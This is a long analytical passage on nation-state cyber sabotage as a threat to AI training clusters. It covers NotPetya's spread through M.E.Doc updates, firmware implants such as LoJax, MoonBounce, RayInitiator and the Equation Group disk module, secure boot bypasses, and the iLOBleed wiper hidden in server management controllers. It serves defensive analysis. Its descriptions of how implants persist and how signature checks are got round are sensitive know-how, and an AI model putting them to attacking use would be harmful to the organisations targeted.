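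The Danish shipping company Maersk, which moves about a fifth of the world's containers, seems to have been infected this way. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* traces the infection to a single computer in the company's Odessa office on which someone had installed the accounting update. The malware then spread across Maersk's whole network.

### A ransom that could not restore anything

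NotPetya looked like ransomware. It displayed a fake Windows disk-check message while it encrypted the disk, then demanded $300 for recovery. Its disk-encrypting code came from Petya, a genuine ransomware program.

Petya shows each victim an installation ID, which contains the information needed to recover that victim's key. The victim sends the ID to the criminals, who extract the key with their private key. Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* found that NotPetya's ID was random data, so the attackers could not extract a key from it. Suiche, in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware*, had reached the same conclusion a few hours earlier.

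The random ID does not by itself rule out recovery, because an attacker could in principle use a random number as a label and look up the matching key in a list. But ESET found that the key contained characters that the ransom screen would not accept, so a victim could not have entered it even if the attackers had supplied it. NotPetya also encrypted individual files by a separate method, and its authors' mistakes there made recovery harder. For example, they did not mark the encrypted files, so it is difficult to tell which ones need decrypting.

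Victims of the May ransomware had been luckier. The attackers published the master keys, and ESET released a decryption tool.

Talos concluded with high confidence that the attackers wanted to destroy data rather than make money. An earlier ransom demand also suggests this. ESET links NotPetya to a group it calls TeleBots, which demanded 222 bitcoins (about $250,000 at the time) in December 2016 after attacking Ukrainian organisations. ESET suspected that the group never expected anyone to pay.

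### How firm the damage figures are

Ukraine's cyber police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine, according to Talos. The true number is probably higher, since some companies may not have reported the attack. Still, 2,000 is a small share of M.E.Doc's users if most Ukrainian businesses had the program. A company presumably escaped if it had not installed the 22 June update or was not running M.E.Doc during those three hours. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, says the attack interrupted banking, power, airports and metro services in Ukraine.

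Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* gives the best figure for a single company, estimating that the attack reduced profits by $250 million to $300 million. Fortune (2018) describes the $300 million as the cost of replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers. Maersk's account suggests that lost business cost more, because most of the effect fell on its container line in the quarter after the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017), the disruption lasted two weeks, and employees used WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes to keep goods moving.

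The American drugmaker Merck reported about $260 million in lost sales for 2017, not counting the cost of repairs. The attack also temporarily stopped production, and Merck borrowed doses of its own vaccine Gardasil 9 from a US government stockpile. The borrowing reduced its third-quarter sales by about $240 million, but Merck said it was also due to higher demand, so the attack does not account for the whole amount.

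The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* gives a larger combined figure of nearly $1 billion in losses for three victims: TNT Express, a delivery company owned by FedEx; a large American drugmaker that is almost certainly Merck; and Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania. The department did not say how much each lost, and the figure comes from an indictment that no court has tested.

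Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group, lost its most important computer systems, including those for surgery and radiology, for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. It had no obvious use for Ukrainian tax software, so NotPetya presumably reached it through another organisation's network.

Together, Maersk and these three victims lost around $1.25 billion. The White House put the worldwide damage at "billions of dollars", which is plausible given how many other companies the attack hit, but it published no calculation. Australia's estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars is too low if the US indictment is right. Popular accounts often give a total of about $10 billion, but none of these government statements contains that number, so it is safer to treat it as a rough guess.

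Most of the victims were in Ukraine, but the exact share is unclear. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports an ESET estimate that 80 per cent of the damage occurred there. ESET can count infected machines among its customers but not their owners' losses, so the figure probably describes infections. If it described financial losses, the $1.25 billion lost by those four companies outside Ukraine would imply losses of at least $5 billion inside it, which no government has claimed. In early Kaspersky figures covering nearly 2,000 users, quoted by the South African technology site htxt, Russia and Ukraine were the worst-affected countries. Kaspersky is a Russian firm, and the location of its customers may have affected this count, as it did in the ASUS case.

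### Attribution and the insurers

ESET connected NotPetya to TeleBots within three days. It also linked TeleBots to the group behind the December 2015 power cuts in Ukraine, but its report on NotPetya did not name a country.

On 15 February 2018, seven and a half months after the attack, the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* announced that Britain held the Russian military responsible. Britain's cyber security agency assessed this as "almost certainly" true. The White House followed within hours, and Australia made the same attribution. In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and accused four of them of developing parts of NotPetya. The Justice Department notes that the charges are only accusations.

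Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the attack had also infected Russian computers. Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer, reported an attack on its servers the same day but said oil production was unaffected (Fortune, 2017). These infections are weak evidence of Russia's innocence, because code that copies itself across every network it can reach will enter Russian companies with links to Ukraine, whoever released it. They are better evidence that the attackers could not control the spread, or did not try to.

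The attribution to a military affected insurance claims, perhaps unintentionally. Merck's property insurers refused to cover its losses on the grounds that their policies excluded acts of war. Merck sued, and the New Jersey courts sided with the company. In 2023 an appeals court held that the exclusion required some military action and did not apply to a cyberattack on an ordinary business. The parties settled before the state's supreme court could rule. The food company Mondelez, which had sued its insurer Zurich over a similar refusal, had already settled in 2022. A government can therefore blame a foreign military for an attack without a court treating the damage as an act of war, at least under the wording of those older policies.

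### Channel and payload

The payload is the part of an attacker's code that does the damage, and in NotPetya's case the payload also spread itself.

If the attackers had used the same tampered updates to send a program that erased each machine but did not spread, it would have destroyed the computers that ran M.E.Doc, mostly in the accounts departments of companies that pay tax in Ukraine. This would have been a serious attack on the Ukrainian economy, but Maersk might have lost one computer in Odessa instead of its worldwide network. Most of the harm outside Ukraine thus came from the payload's ability to spread.

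The attackers could have used the company codes to limit the attack further by leaving out the Ukrainian branches of foreign firms. ESET and Talos do not report whether the attackers used the codes to choose victims on 27 June. Doing so would have made little difference, because NotPetya did not check a company code before copying itself to the next machine. Attackers who release self-spreading code may be unable to control where it ends up, even if they choose the first victims carefully.

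Investigators disagree about whether the attackers wanted foreign victims. ESET thinks they underestimated how far the code would spread. Talos counts organisations that chose to do business with Ukraine among the targets, which would make the foreign damage at least partly deliberate. The limit on the Windows exploit fits ESET's view slightly better, since attackers who wanted as many victims as possible could have let it search the whole internet, as WannaCry did. But they almost certainly knew that international companies connect their offices' networks.

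ESET's explanation is more worrying than Talos's for a state that hopes to sabotage one target without collateral damage, because it means that an experienced group misjudged the result even after sending ransomware through the same channel less than six weeks earlier. Talos's explanation would show only that one attacker didn't mind harming bystanders.

An accident seven years later showed that a payload does not have to spread itself to cause worldwide harm. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its software, which crashed millions of Windows machines and forced airlines, banks and hospitals around the world to suspend services. The software includes a driver that runs in the Windows kernel, so one bad file could crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike soon withdrew the update, but many of the affected machines crashed again each time they restarted,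 and staff had to repair them by hand.

M.E.Doc was a product for Ukrainian taxpayers, so NotPetya could do widespread harm abroad only by spreading itself. CrowdStrike's customers were already worldwide, and the company sent its faulty update to all of them at once instead of testing it on a small group first. The payload's ability to spread therefore explains the collateral damage from M.E.Doc, but a harmful update to a product that large organisations use everywhere could cause such damage without spreading itself.

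The cases differ in how widely customers used the product, whether the code spread by itself, and whether anyone filtered the victims:

| Case | Where the product was in use | Did the code spread by itself? | Did anyone filter the victims? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Companies doing business in Ukraine | Yes | No evidence of it | Whole company networks disabled in many countries |
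| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Large organisations worldwide | No | No | Millions of machines crashed |
| Viasat, 2022 | One European satellite network | No | No visible attempt | Tens of thousands of modems disabled, most of them outside Ukraine |
| ShadowHammer, 2018 | ASUS computers worldwide | No | Yes, by a list in the code | A few hundred machines targeted; no known damage |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers | No | Yes, by the attackers' server | Fewer than 100 customers' systems entered |

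Filtering limited the attacks in both cases where the attackers clearly used it, but those attackers were spying. The table contains no example of attackers who filtered carefully and then destroyed something. Spies have a strong reason to filter, because every extra victim might discover the operation. Saboteurs have less reason to worry about discovery, because they are about to reveal the attack anyway. Their main reason to spare bystanders would have to be something else, such as fear of retaliation from the bystanders' governments.

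Victims can also limit the spread. Talos advised companies with ties to Ukraine to keep M.E.Doc and similar software on a separate part of their network and to monitor connections to their Ukrainian branches. Maersk would have suffered much less damage if a computer in Odessa had not been able to reach the machines that ran its terminals. The separation between parts of Viasat's network protected its government customers in the same way.

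A state attacking an AI cluster could avoid collateral damage like NotPetya's by using a payload that does not copy itself. This is easy only if the compromised product runs on the cluster. If the attacker has compromised another program, such as the operator's accounting software, the payload has to get from an office computer to the servers. Self-spreading code could do this, but it could also spread to the operator's customers and suppliers. Attackers could instead move through the network by hand, as they did after the SolarWinds compromise, but this takes longer and gives the operator more chances to notice them.

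### An access the attackers could use only once

Talos judged that the attackers "burned a significant capability" on 27 June. They gave up the backdoor in M.E.Doc and control of its update server, and so lost the ability to run any code they liked in most Ukrainian businesses. Ukrainian police seized the vendor's servers the following week.

Talos had moderate confidence that the attackers would not have given up this access unless they already had, or could easily get, similar access to their most important target networks. ESET likewise asked which other vendors the group might have compromised without yet using the access. The attackers may instead have valued the backdoor less than Talos assumed. If a routine update had removed most of their access in May, they had good reason to use the backdoor quickly in June. They could probably have restored it again, though, because they still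 had the stolen credentials and apparently the source code.

A state can spy through a vendor until someone notices, but one act of open sabotage ends that access. A state that wrecked a rival's training run through a vendor's updates would lose its view into that vendor's other customers and could not use the same route when the rival started again. To keep threatening the rival, it would need a second compromised vendor in reserve, and the rival would by then be examining all of its suppliers.

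## Firmware implants that survive disk wiping and reinstallation

NotPetya destroyed the data on its victims' disks, so a company with good backups could recover by erasing each machine and reinstalling everything. Erasing and reinstalling usually removes a spy's backdoor too, but it does not remove an implant in firmware. Since 2015, security firms and governments have described at least six operations that used firmware implants, and they or others have linked most of these operations to states.

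### Where the implant is and how it returns

A PC or server keeps its boot firmware on a flash memory chip soldered to the motherboard. A disk drive has its own firmware, which runs on a small controller inside the drive and is stored outside the space where the computer keeps files. Erasing a disk clears only that space. Routers and firewalls keep their system software in flash memory, along with the bootloader that loads it. Servers have another chip for the management controller, where attackers hid an implant called iLOBleed.

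Some boot software is stored on the disk, in a small partition that the firmware reads at start-up. Malware there also runs before Windows, but Kaspersky notes that formatting the disk and reinstalling would typically remove it.

ESET's *LoJax* (2018) traces how an implant in a motherboard's firmware gets back into a clean copy of Windows. The implant is named after LoJack, an anti-theft program that many laptop makers built into their firmware so that a thief could not remove it by wiping the disk. The attackers used the same method. When the machine powers on, the firmware loads the attackers' module along with its own. Just before Windows starts, the module writes two programs to the disk and changes a setting so that Windows runs one of them instead of its usual disk check. That program installs the other as a permanent background service and then restores the setting. The module does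 this at every start, so it also infects a new copy of Windows on a new disk.

The background service was a copy of LoJack's program with only a few dozen bytes changed. Many antivirus products listed LoJack as trusted software, so they were less likely to flag the copy.

### Inside the disk drive

Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes a spying group that could rewrite hard drive firmware, an ability that Kaspersky said exceeded anything it had seen. The firm recovered two versions of the firmware-rewriting module from two of the group's spying tools. The version apparently built in 2010 worked on six categories of drive, and the 2013 version worked on twelve, including drives from Seagate, Western Digital, Samsung and Toshiba. The module could also create hidden storage on the drive that survived formatting.

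Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the group in over 30 countries, but found that the group had targeted only a few of them with the disk module (at most about 1 per cent, if "a few" means three to five). The group usually began with a small implant that checked whether a victim was interesting, and sent a fuller tool only to those that were. The disk module then picked out a drive by its serial number.

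Kaspersky found that the group had used two previously unknown flaws before they appeared in Stuxnet, and concluded that the group and Stuxnet's developers were either the same people or worked closely together. It did not name a country. A leaked catalogue of tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) lists a program that implanted code in hard-drive firmware. Journalists concluded that the malware was the NSA's, as in Motherboard's *The Only Way You Can Delete This NSA Malware*. The evidence is strong but circumstantial, and it comes from a security firm and leaked documents, not from a government's attribution.

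Vitaly Kamluk, a Kaspersky researcher quoted by Threatpost, said the module had "the ultimate resilience to removal". It can survive attempts to clean the drive because the corrupted firmware carries out any command to erase or update the drive. But replacing the drive removes the implant, and drives are cheap.

### On the motherboard

ESET's discovery of LoJax began with the altered LoJack program, which another security firm, Arbor Networks, reported in May 2018. Alongside some copies of the program, ESET found a tool that recorded details of a machine's firmware, another that copied the contents of the flash chip, and a third that wrote them back with the attackers' module added. ESET searched the data from its new firmware scanner for that module and found at least one machine that had it. The targets were mostly government bodies in the Balkans and in central and eastern Europe. ESET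 thinks most of them had only the Windows program.

ESET attributed LoJax with high confidence to Sednit, a group also known as Fancy Bear. ESET's policy is not to link groups to states. The US Justice Department has blamed Sednit for hacking the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 election, and charged Russian military intelligence officers over the hack.

Kaspersky's *MosaicRegressor* (2020) describes a spying campaign with several dozen victims between 2017 and 2019, among them diplomats and charities with some connection to North Korea. Only two also had an implant in their motherboard firmware, which Kaspersky's firmware scanner detected. The implant put a malicious program in the Windows startup folder and put it back if someone deleted it. Kaspersky thinks a Chinese-speaking group was responsible and connects it, with low confidence, to groups that use a backdoor called Winnti.

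The MosaicRegressor attackers built most of their implant from the source code of Hacking Team, an Italian surveillance company whose files leaked in 2015. ESET found strong evidence that LoJax used a component from the same leak. Two unrelated groups could therefore build on a commercial product instead of inventing the technique, so a firmware implant is not necessarily a sign of exceptional skill.

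Kaspersky's scanner also found MoonBounce, on a single machine, in 2021. LoJax and MosaicRegressor had added new modules to the firmware, whereas MoonBounce altered an existing one, so a defender who checked only the list of modules would have found nothing added. The implant ran entirely in memory and left no files on the disk. Kaspersky found other malware on several machines in the same network, and attributed the operation with medium to high confidence to APT41, a group widely reported to be Chinese-speaking. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of transportation companies via UEFI firmware implant* (2022) lists China as the suspected sponsor and espionage as the type of incident.

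Kaspersky called MoonBounce the third publicly known implant in a motherboard's flash chip, after LoJax and MosaicRegressor. Another followed within months (Schneier, 2022, *New UEFI Rootkit*).

### Routers and firewalls

Routers and firewalls often lack the security software that office computers usually run, and they have access to all the traffic that passes through them. In September 2023, American and Japanese agencies warned that a group called BlackTech had replaced the firmware of some Cisco routers (NSA, *People's Republic of China-Linked Cyber Actors Hide in Router Firmware*, 2023). This attribution came from governments, unlike those for MosaicRegressor and MoonBounce.

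BlackTech targeted small routers at the overseas subsidiaries of American and Japanese companies and used the trust between office networks to reach headquarters. The attackers already had administrator rights on the routers when they changed the firmware. Their version let them log in without leaving a record and ignored the router's rules about who could connect. They could switch the backdoor on or off by sending the router a specially formed packet. The agencies did not say how many routers they had found.

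In May 2025, several government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on its ASA 5500-X firewalls, according to Cisco (2025). NCSC's *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025) describes the malware on them. The attackers had altered the bootloader so that it changed the system software in memory each time the firewall started. They could then make the firewall run their code by sending what looked like an ordinary VPN login request. That code, LINE VIPER, copied network traffic, recorded the commands that administrators typed, and let the attackers' devices bypass the VPN's login checks.

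The bootloader implant, RayInitiator, survived restarts and firmware upgrades. The versions of LINE VIPER that NCSC analysed ran on firewall software that was fully up to date at the time. NCSC found that the attackers customised both programs for each victim, so it did not publish file fingerprints, because one victim's would not match another's. NHS Digital's *Active campaign targeting vulnerabilities in Cisco VPN devices* attributes the attacks to the state-sponsored group behind ArcaneDoor, a campaign against Cisco firewalls that came to light in 2024. This attribution does not identify the state.

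On 23 April 2026, CISA and NCSC reported more malware from the same attacks, a backdoor called FIRESTARTER that investigators had found on a Cisco firewall at a US federal civilian agency. According to the security firm Field Effect, it survived the security updates that Cisco released in September 2025. An organisation that installed those updates at once but did nothing else could therefore have kept the intruder for about seven months before the warning. WASOC's *Continued Evolution of Persistence Against Cisco Secure Firewall ASA* (2026), a Western Australian government notice, says that the attackers installed the malware through the flaws that those updates fixed.

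### Which remedy works

The right remedy depends on where the implant is. In the table, "board" means a computer's motherboard or an entire router or firewall.

| Where the implant is | Example | Reinstall the operating system | Replace the disk | Update the firmware | Replace the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot partition on the disk | BlackLotus | Usually works, if the disk is formatted first | Works | Does not work | Does not work |
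| The disk drive's own firmware | Equation Group | Does not work | Works | Does not work | Does not work |
| Flash chip on the motherboard | LoJax, MosaicRegressor, MoonBounce | Does not work | Does not work | Works only if the update rewrites the whole boot-firmware region | Works |
| Router's system software, sometimes also its bootloader | BlackTech | Same as updating the firmware | Not applicable | Probably works if the bootloader is unaltered | Works |
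| Firewall's bootloader | RayInitiator | Same as updating the firmware | Not applicable | Does not work | Works |

Replacing the part that contains the implant works in every case in the table, but replacing a different part leaves the implant in place. ESET says that rewriting a motherboard's flash chip is not a task for the average computer owner, and that the only alternative is to replace the motherboard. Kaspersky's products detect such implants but do not remove them automatically, because a mistake in rewriting the firmware could cause damage.

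These implants therefore meet the persistence premise against routine cleaning, but not against a victim who knows where to look. A data centre's technicians would also find the repair easier than a home user would. If rewriting one server's chip took half an hour, 20 technicians could repair 2,000 servers in 50 working hours each, or a little over a week. They would first need to know which chip held the implant and have a trustworthy copy of the firmware. An operator that found one implant might want to inspect every other server before trusting the cluster again, which could take longer than the repairs.

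Persistent access is also different from persistent damage. The computers that LoJax infected kept working, as a spy would want. To keep a rival's cluster out of use, a state would have to cause damage that takes a long time to repair, and none of these cases involved such damage.

### Secure boot and the hardware root of trust

Secure boot is a chain of signature checks. At each stage of start-up, the software already running checks the signature on the next piece before loading it, and start-up stops if the piece has been altered. No earlier software checks the first piece, called the root of trust, so the whole chain depends on it being genuine.

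On an ordinary PC, Secure Boot has its root of trust in the motherboard's flash chip. It can detect a tampered boot program on the disk, but ESET concluded that it would not have stopped LoJax, because the attackers had changed the contents of the flash chip, which Secure Boot does not check. A hardware root of trust starts verification earlier, in the processor or another part that attackers cannot rewrite with software. Intel's version, Boot Guard, has been available since 2013. ESET says that Boot Guard, if properly configured, would have prevented a machine from starting after the LoJax attackers altered its firmware.

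Cisco's firewalls offer limited evidence that this protection works. Infosecurity Magazine's *ArcaneDoor Threat Actor Resurfaces in Continued Attacks Against Cisco Firewalls* reports that Cisco found altered boot firmware only on ASA 5500-X models designed before it introduced Secure Boot and its own hardware protection, Trust Anchor. But Cisco also said it had seen no successful use of the flaws on 5500-X models with these protections, so the attackers may never have got far enough on those models for the boot checks to matter.

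The malware of 2026 can survive upgrades on firewalls that support Secure Boot. Cisco said in 2025 that all its Firepower and Secure Firewall models support Secure Boot and Trust Anchors, but its later advisory lists seven series of those models as affected by the new way of surviving upgrades, and the ASA 5500-X as unaffected. Secure Boot checks the software that a device loads as it starts. An upgrade usually carries over settings and stored data, which those checks may not cover, so an implant might persist there without altering any boot firmware. Replacing old firewalls with models that have Secure Boot, as the agencies and Cisco recommend, therefore removes one place where an implant can persist but leaves others.

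Attackers have also bypassed signature checks by using genuinely signed software. BlackTech first installed an old, legitimate version of Cisco's firmware, then altered it in memory so that it would accept their unsigned version. One of Equation Group's tools got into the Windows kernel through a flaw in a driver from a CD-copying program. Researchers had discovered the flaw in 2009, but nobody had revoked the driver's signature by 2015. The tools that installed LoJax used a signed driver from a free hardware utility. Schneier (2023) reported in *BlackLotus Malware Hijacks Windows Secure Boot Process* that BlackLotus could infect fully updated Windows machines with Secure Boot turned on. It used an old boot program that Microsoft had signed. A signature check can reject this kind of software only if the vendor revokes old versions, which may stop some customers' machines from starting.

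Firmware is also vulnerable when its maker fails to turn on the protections that stop other software from writing to the flash chip. The LoJax tool that ESET examined could not have altered the firmware on a modern machine with these protections correctly configured.

None of these defences would stop an attacker who controls the vendor's build system or signing key, because the malicious firmware would carry a valid signature, as the tampered Orion updates did. A hardware root of trust therefore protects an AI cluster well against an intruder with administrator rights on a server, but poorly against a state that has compromised the firmware vendor.

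### Rare, or rarely looked for

Researchers have confirmed very few infected machines. ESET found at least one with LoJax, and Kaspersky found two with MosaicRegressor and one with MoonBounce. Kaspersky gives three reasons why such finds are uncommon: security products have little visibility into firmware, the attack takes advanced skills, and a group risks losing a valuable tool each time it uses one. The last two reasons would limit how often groups use the implants, but the first means that some may go undetected.

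There is good evidence that attackers use firmware implants sparingly. Equation Group seems to have used its disk module on about 1 in 100 of its known victims, and the MosaicRegressor group used firmware implants on two out of several dozen. But the MosaicRegressor count covers 2017 to 2019, and Kaspersky added its firmware scanner to its products only at the beginning of 2019, so some earlier victims may have had an implant that nobody could look for.

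Leaks also showed that the tools existed well before anyone found a victim. Hacking Team's files became public in 2015, and leaked CIA documents described a similar implant for Apple computers. ESET knew of no published case of a real victim before the one it reported in 2018. In all three motherboard cases, a security firm confirmed the infection with a scanner it had only recently developed. These scanners read the boot firmware, so they reveal little about implants inside disk drives.

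Both explanations are probably partly right. Attackers seem to use firmware implants on only a small share of their victims, and defenders have inspected too few chips to know how small. Neither ESET nor Kaspersky published the number of machines it had scanned, so the four confirmed infections are not enough to calculate a rate. For routers, the agencies recommend regularly comparing firmware with copies known to be good. An AI company could do the same on its servers, and the results would be more useful to it than any estimate based on other people's laptops.

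### How an implant gets onto the chip

The attackers in these cases seem to have installed their implants one machine at a time. BlackTech already controlled the routers, and ESET's best guess is that the LoJax tools arrived through a backdoor the group already had on the computer. Kaspersky assumes that the MoonBounce attackers worked remotely. For MosaicRegressor, it suggested that someone may have started the computer from a prepared USB stick, as Hacking Team's instructions required. It had no evidence of a compromised update mechanism but could not rule one out. The record of firmware implants therefore supports the claim that a state can stay on a machine, but is little evidence that it can reach one through the vendor.

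The attackers also had to fit each implant to particular hardware. ESET found that the tool for writing LoJax to the flash chip worked with one firmware image and could not easily be used with others. The attackers behind MoonBounce would have needed a copy of the victim's original firmware to modify. RayInitiator ran on one family of Cisco firewalls, all past the end of support or close to it. Even Equation Group, which perhaps had the most resources of these attackers, took about three years to extend its implant from six categories of drive to twelve.

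An attacker who wanted to infect every computer in an office network with twenty different models would need up to twenty versions of the implant, each tested to make sure it didn't stop machines from starting. AI clusters are much more uniform. If an operator buys thousands of identical servers with identical firmware, an attacker who gets the implant working on one could reuse it on the rest.

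## Attacks through server management controllers: iLOBleed

The baseboard management controllers (BMCs) on a cluster's servers are uniform in the same way. Attackers have already used an implant in a controller to destroy data. The Iranian security firm Amnpardaz described the implant, which it called iLOBleed, in December 2021. It's the only destructive controller implant on public record, and nobody has reported that the known implants in motherboards, disk drives and firewalls were used to destroy data.

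### A second computer on the board

A BMC has its own processor, memory, storage and operating system, as HD Moore explains in *Lights Out* (2026), a talk about controller research at runZero, the security firm he runs. The BMC starts before any of the server's own software. With one login, an administrator can see the server's screen, type on its keyboard, choose which disk it starts from and replace its firmware. An intruder with the same login can do the same.

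Ordinary security software runs on the server's main processor and checks what passes through the operating system, so it cannot inspect the BMC's programs, which run on a different processor and are stored on a different chip. The BMC usually has its own network connection, but on some servers it shares the main network port, which Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* advises against.

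Some controllers can also read the server's memory without the operating system detecting it. Moore cites a defensive example from 2019, when researchers used an HPE controller to read NotPetya's encryption keys from the memory of a locked server. An attacker could use the same access to copy passwords from a working server.

An intruder can also move from the server into the BMC. On many servers, a program with administrator rights can change the BMC's accounts or firmware without knowing the BMC's password. An intruder with these rights can therefore hide in the BMC and remain there after the owner reinstalls the operating system.

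### Repeated wiping in Iran

iLOBleed altered the firmware of iLO 4, the fourth generation of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's (HPE) Integrated Lights-Out controllers. Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which attackers hid in iLO to survive reinstallation, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. The known victims were Iranian organisations, but Amnpardaz did not name them or say how many there were.

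IT World Canada reports that the attackers added their own module to the firmware and altered several of HPE's. One change blocked firmware updates while still showing the usual messages, writing the usual log entries and displaying the new version number. An administrator who updated the controller to remove the implant would have believed that the update had worked.

The attackers overlooked HPE's redesign of the login page, so an infected controller still showed the old one. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces Amnpardaz's picture of a controller that reported version 2.55 but showed the login page from version 2.30. The attackers could easily have copied the new page in a later version of the implant, so administrators could not rely on this clue for long.

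Amnpardaz then released a free scanner that copies the firmware and compares it with genuine versions, according to Padvish, the firm's antivirus brand. HPE does not normally let owners read the firmware, so the scanner exploits known flaws in older versions to read it. Critical Insight advised owners to contact HPE instead of using the scanner, because using it might breach the warranty.

When Amnpardaz discovered the implant, the attackers were wiping the server's disks. They had set the implant to repeat the wipe at intervals, so a restored server would lose its data again. Amnpardaz thought the attackers wanted to cover their tracks. TechTarget's *Threat actors target HPE iLO hardware with rootkit attack* quotes the firm's view that using such a costly tool to destroy data was "a blatant mistake", because the damage made discovery more likely.

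Repeated wiping would be a mistake for a spy, but it could serve a saboteur because it prolongs the outage and makes the owner doubt every repaired machine. One wipe is enough to remove evidence from a disk, so the repetition suggests that damage was at least part of the aim.

An AI company might lose less data from disk wiping than an ordinary business would. AI companies regularly save copies of a model during training, and a company that keeps these on separate storage would lose only the work since the last copy if an attacker wiped its servers' own disks. The servers would still be unusable until someone cleaned the controllers. Eclypsium has demonstrated that an attacker can disable a server remotely through its BMC, but iLOBleed's operators are not known to have done this.

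The wiping destroyed the evidence of how the attackers got in. They could have used the controller's network port or administrator rights on the server itself, so unplugging the controller's cable would not have ruled out an infection. The Hacker News (2021) reports that owners cannot turn iLO off completely. None of the accounts suggests that the attackers tampered with HPE's updates before customers received them. iLOBleed is good evidence that attackers can use controller firmware for sabotage but, like the other firmware implants, it does little to show that they can get in through a vendor.

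The attack remains unattributed. Amnpardaz inferred from the attack's cost that the attackers were an advanced persistent threat, usually a state-backed group, but it named no group or country. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* notes that the United States and Israel are suspected of earlier sophisticated attacks on Iran. This is a reason to consider them, but not evidence that either was responsible.

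### HPE's patch and the older firmware

HPE (2022) told customers that iLOBleed used a flaw in iLO 4 that the company had disclosed and fixed in 2017, and that iLO 2, 3 and 5 were not affected. A spokesperson told TechTarget the year was 2018. The two dates may refer to different flaws. In June 2018 HPE (2018) fixed another flaw, in both iLO 4 and iLO 5. *HPE iLO 5 security* (Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny, 2021) describes it as a way around the signature check on updates. An attacker could have used the first flaw to get into the controller and the second to install altered firmware, though HPE has not said so.

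Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, argues that HPE's newer servers can be affected too. iLO 5 has a hardware root of trust, which iLO 4 lacks, but an attacker may be able to replace its current firmware with an older version that still has known flaws. iLO 5 has a setting that blocks such downgrades, but it is off by default, and earlier servers don't have it.

HPE's and Eclypsium's statements are compatible, because HPE was describing which versions contain the 2017 flaw, while Eclypsium was considering whether an attacker could reinstall a vulnerable version. Installing the update, as HPE advised, would protect a clean server against that flaw but would not help an infected one, because the implant would fake the installation.

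There is no good evidence that iLOBleed has infected an iLO 5 controller. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's support forum, someone who claimed to work for Amnpardaz wrote that the attacks had affected fully patched servers, including some with iLO 5, but that the firm had found the implant only in iLO 4. Downgrading the firmware is more useful for staying on a server than for breaking into one, because an attacker who can do it already has considerable control.

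iLO 4 belongs to older servers that an AI company would be unlikely to use in a new cluster. An attacker would need a different implant for the controllers on current AI servers, and nobody has publicly documented one.

### Flaws, exploited flaws and implants

Researchers have found many flaws in server management controllers, but there is much less evidence of attackers exploiting them, and less still of attackers leaving implants behind.

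In the Cloudborne demonstration, published in 2019, Eclypsium researchers rented a whole server from IBM's cloud service, made a harmless change to its BMC firmware and created an extra BMC account. They returned the server and later rented it again. IBM had removed the account but not the firmware change, so a malicious customer could have left an implant for whoever rented the server next. IBM responded by reinstalling controller firmware before passing a server to another customer. Nobody reported that an attacker had used the method.

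Attackers have used a flaw in MegaRAC, controller software that the American company AMI supplies to server makers. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* disclosed that an attacker could bypass the login remotely. On 25 June 2025, CISA added the flaw, CVE-2024-54085, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Moore says it was the first controller flaw on the list. The listing does not identify the attackers or their victims, and it is not evidence that they installed an implant.

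Criminals had exploited controllers before that. Eclypsium says the JungleSec ransomware, which Moore dates to 2018, spread through them. Eclypsium also found 7,799 HPE controllers on the public internet, of which 44 showed signs of ransomware on their login pages. The US government therefore formally recorded such an attack, through CISA's list, several years after the first ones.

The AMI flaw matters for supply chains because more than a dozen server vendors use AMI's MegaRAC software, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software*. Models confirmed to be vulnerable include the HPE Cray XD670, a server built for AI training. When Eclypsium found earlier flaws in MegaRAC, iTnews' *Vulnerabilities in "lights out" server management firmware* listed Nvidia and the Chinese companies Huawei and Inspur among AMI's customers.

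A state that secretly added code to MegaRAC might therefore reach servers from many manufacturers, much as the 3CX attackers reached customers who did not use X_TRADER. But it would have to wait for each manufacturer to adopt the new version and for operators to install it. The AMI case involved a mistake in the software, and there is no evidence that anyone tampered with AMI's build system.

### Two scans in 2026

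In 2026, two security firms measured how many controllers were exposed to the internet. Both sell security products and so benefit from public concern. Their headline totals differ widely, mainly because they counted different things.

Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) describes a scan by the Israeli firm Lava for controllers that answered requests in IPMI, a standard language for managing servers. Lava found 36,872, and 24,650 of them sent a value computed from an account's password before the requester had logged in. An attacker can test guesses against this value on another computer, so the controller records no failed logins. The standard requires this exchange, so manufacturers cannot fix the problem without abandoning that version of IPMI.

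Moore's scan covered every kind of remote-management device, including power units and serial consoles, which give text access to other machines. It found 126,151 hosts, but judged 22 per cent of them to be decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers. About 40,600 of the hosts answered IPMI requests, only about 10 per cent more than Lava found. Another of Moore's slides has slightly different totals, without explaining why:

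| | Lava | Moore, main count | Moore, second count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All management devices | Not counted | 126,151 | 125,430 |
| Controllers of all kinds | Not counted | 83,659 | 82,455 |
| Devices that answered IPMI requests | 36,872 | 40,634 | 50,945 |
| Devices that gave out password material | 24,650 | 24,129 | 23,288 |
| Share of those answering | 67% | 59% | 46% |

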